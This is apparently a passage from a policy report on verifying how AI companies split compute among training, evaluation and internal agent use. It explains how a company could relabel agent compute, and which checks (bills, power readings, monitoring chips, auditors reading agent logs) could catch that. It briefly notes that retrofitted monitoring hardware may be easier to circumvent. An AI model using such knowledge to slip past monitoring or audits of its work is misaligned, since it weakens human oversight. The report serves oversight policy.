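Internal inference, the category that matters most for automation, doesn't appear in any of these estimates. OpenAI might have counted its researchers' use of its models under either R&D or inference. Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from its chips and dates, but there is little public evidence of an agent's work.

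### How a company could misreport

Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention. It might also overstate it, for instance to impress investors or to sell its agents to other companies. It could do either without making up any GPU-hours.

Suppose 12% of a company's compute runs agents that work for its staff. The company counts 5 percentage points as post-training because those agents were writing training data, and another 3 as evaluation because those agents were testing models. It then reports the remaining 4% as internal inference. The company could defend each choice, and its total would still match its electricity and cloud bills.

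Publishing the labelling rules would make this easier to spot, and so would a separate figure for all compute that agents used or started. But someone still has to check that the company followed its own rules. The available checks cover different parts of the breakdown:

| Source of evidence | Total compute | Training or inference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Good for rented machines | No | No |
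| Power use | Rough | Possibly, with frequent readings | No |
| Hardware measurements | Good if they cover every machine | Usually | Very little |
| Auditor reading sampled jobs and agent logs | Only if the list of jobs is complete | Yes | Usually |

Bills are most useful for finding work that is missing from the job records. If a company's providers charged it for 100 million GPU-hours and its job records add up to 95 million, an auditor should ask about the other 5 million. Some of those hours may have been idle time on reserved machines. But internal inference might take only 5% of all compute, so a gap this size could hide all of it.

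An auditor would need the invoices, because public filings often don't show enough. The Substack newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus lists a smaller deal separately, at $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-centre clusters, but even that entry shows only how much capacity Anthropic reserved, not how much it used.

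Power use can help estimate a company's compute whether it owns or rents the machines. Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The result of such a conversion is sensitive to the power assumed per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. A 140-megawatt site could run 100,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, about 117,000 at 1.2 kilowatts, or 88,000 at 1.6. Internal inference may use less compute than an error of that size.

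A site's owner may not be the one using it, either. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its power bills include the electricity used for their work. Power is also a poor guide to how much agents do, because newer hardware gets more agent work out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

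Special hardware could eventually make the totals more trustworthy. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose equipping AI chips with a small processor that monitors how they are used, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. One application is a verifiable count of the FLOP in a training run that uses many chips. They developed the idea partly for international agreements, where there may be no cloud provider that every country trusts to inspect its AI work.

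One rough estimate is that chips with the processor built in would take 3.7–7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work on them. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster, but it might then be easier to circumvent. A reliable FLOP count also wouldn't show what the compute was used for. To determine that, the processor would have to inspect much more of the workload.

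Only an audit of the labels can check whether jobs belong in the categories that make the company look good. The auditor should first use bills and power records to check that the list of jobs is complete, then choose which jobs to examine, including all the largest ones. If the company chose the sample, it could leave out the doubtful cases. The auditor would also need access to configuration files and some agent logs, which raises the same privacy problems as letting colleagues read them.

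Anthropic plans to allow something close to this by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include monitoring metrics such as Anthropic's compute allocation. Their findings should be much stronger evidence than a company's own statement, provided that they can publish their disagreements and Anthropic can't restrict which jobs they examine.

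### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the compute used to train each model, for example in FLOP, along with the training time and energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish the figures. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider learns that it will.

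These duties apply to models, so they don't produce a breakdown of a company's compute. The documents don't have to show how much went to customers, staff using agents, or unsuccessful experiments. The final runs of released models made up only about 7% of OpenAI's 2024 spending. The Commission's broader definition of cumulative training compute would add some synthetic data generation, but most of the spending would probably still fall outside it.

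California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers internal use more directly, requiring large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company could comply by explaining its procedures without reporting how much compute its agents use.

In December 2026, six US companies also agreed to hire outside auditors. It isn't yet clear whether those audits will cover compute use. An auditor could review a company's safety procedures in detail without comparing its job records with its cloud bills.
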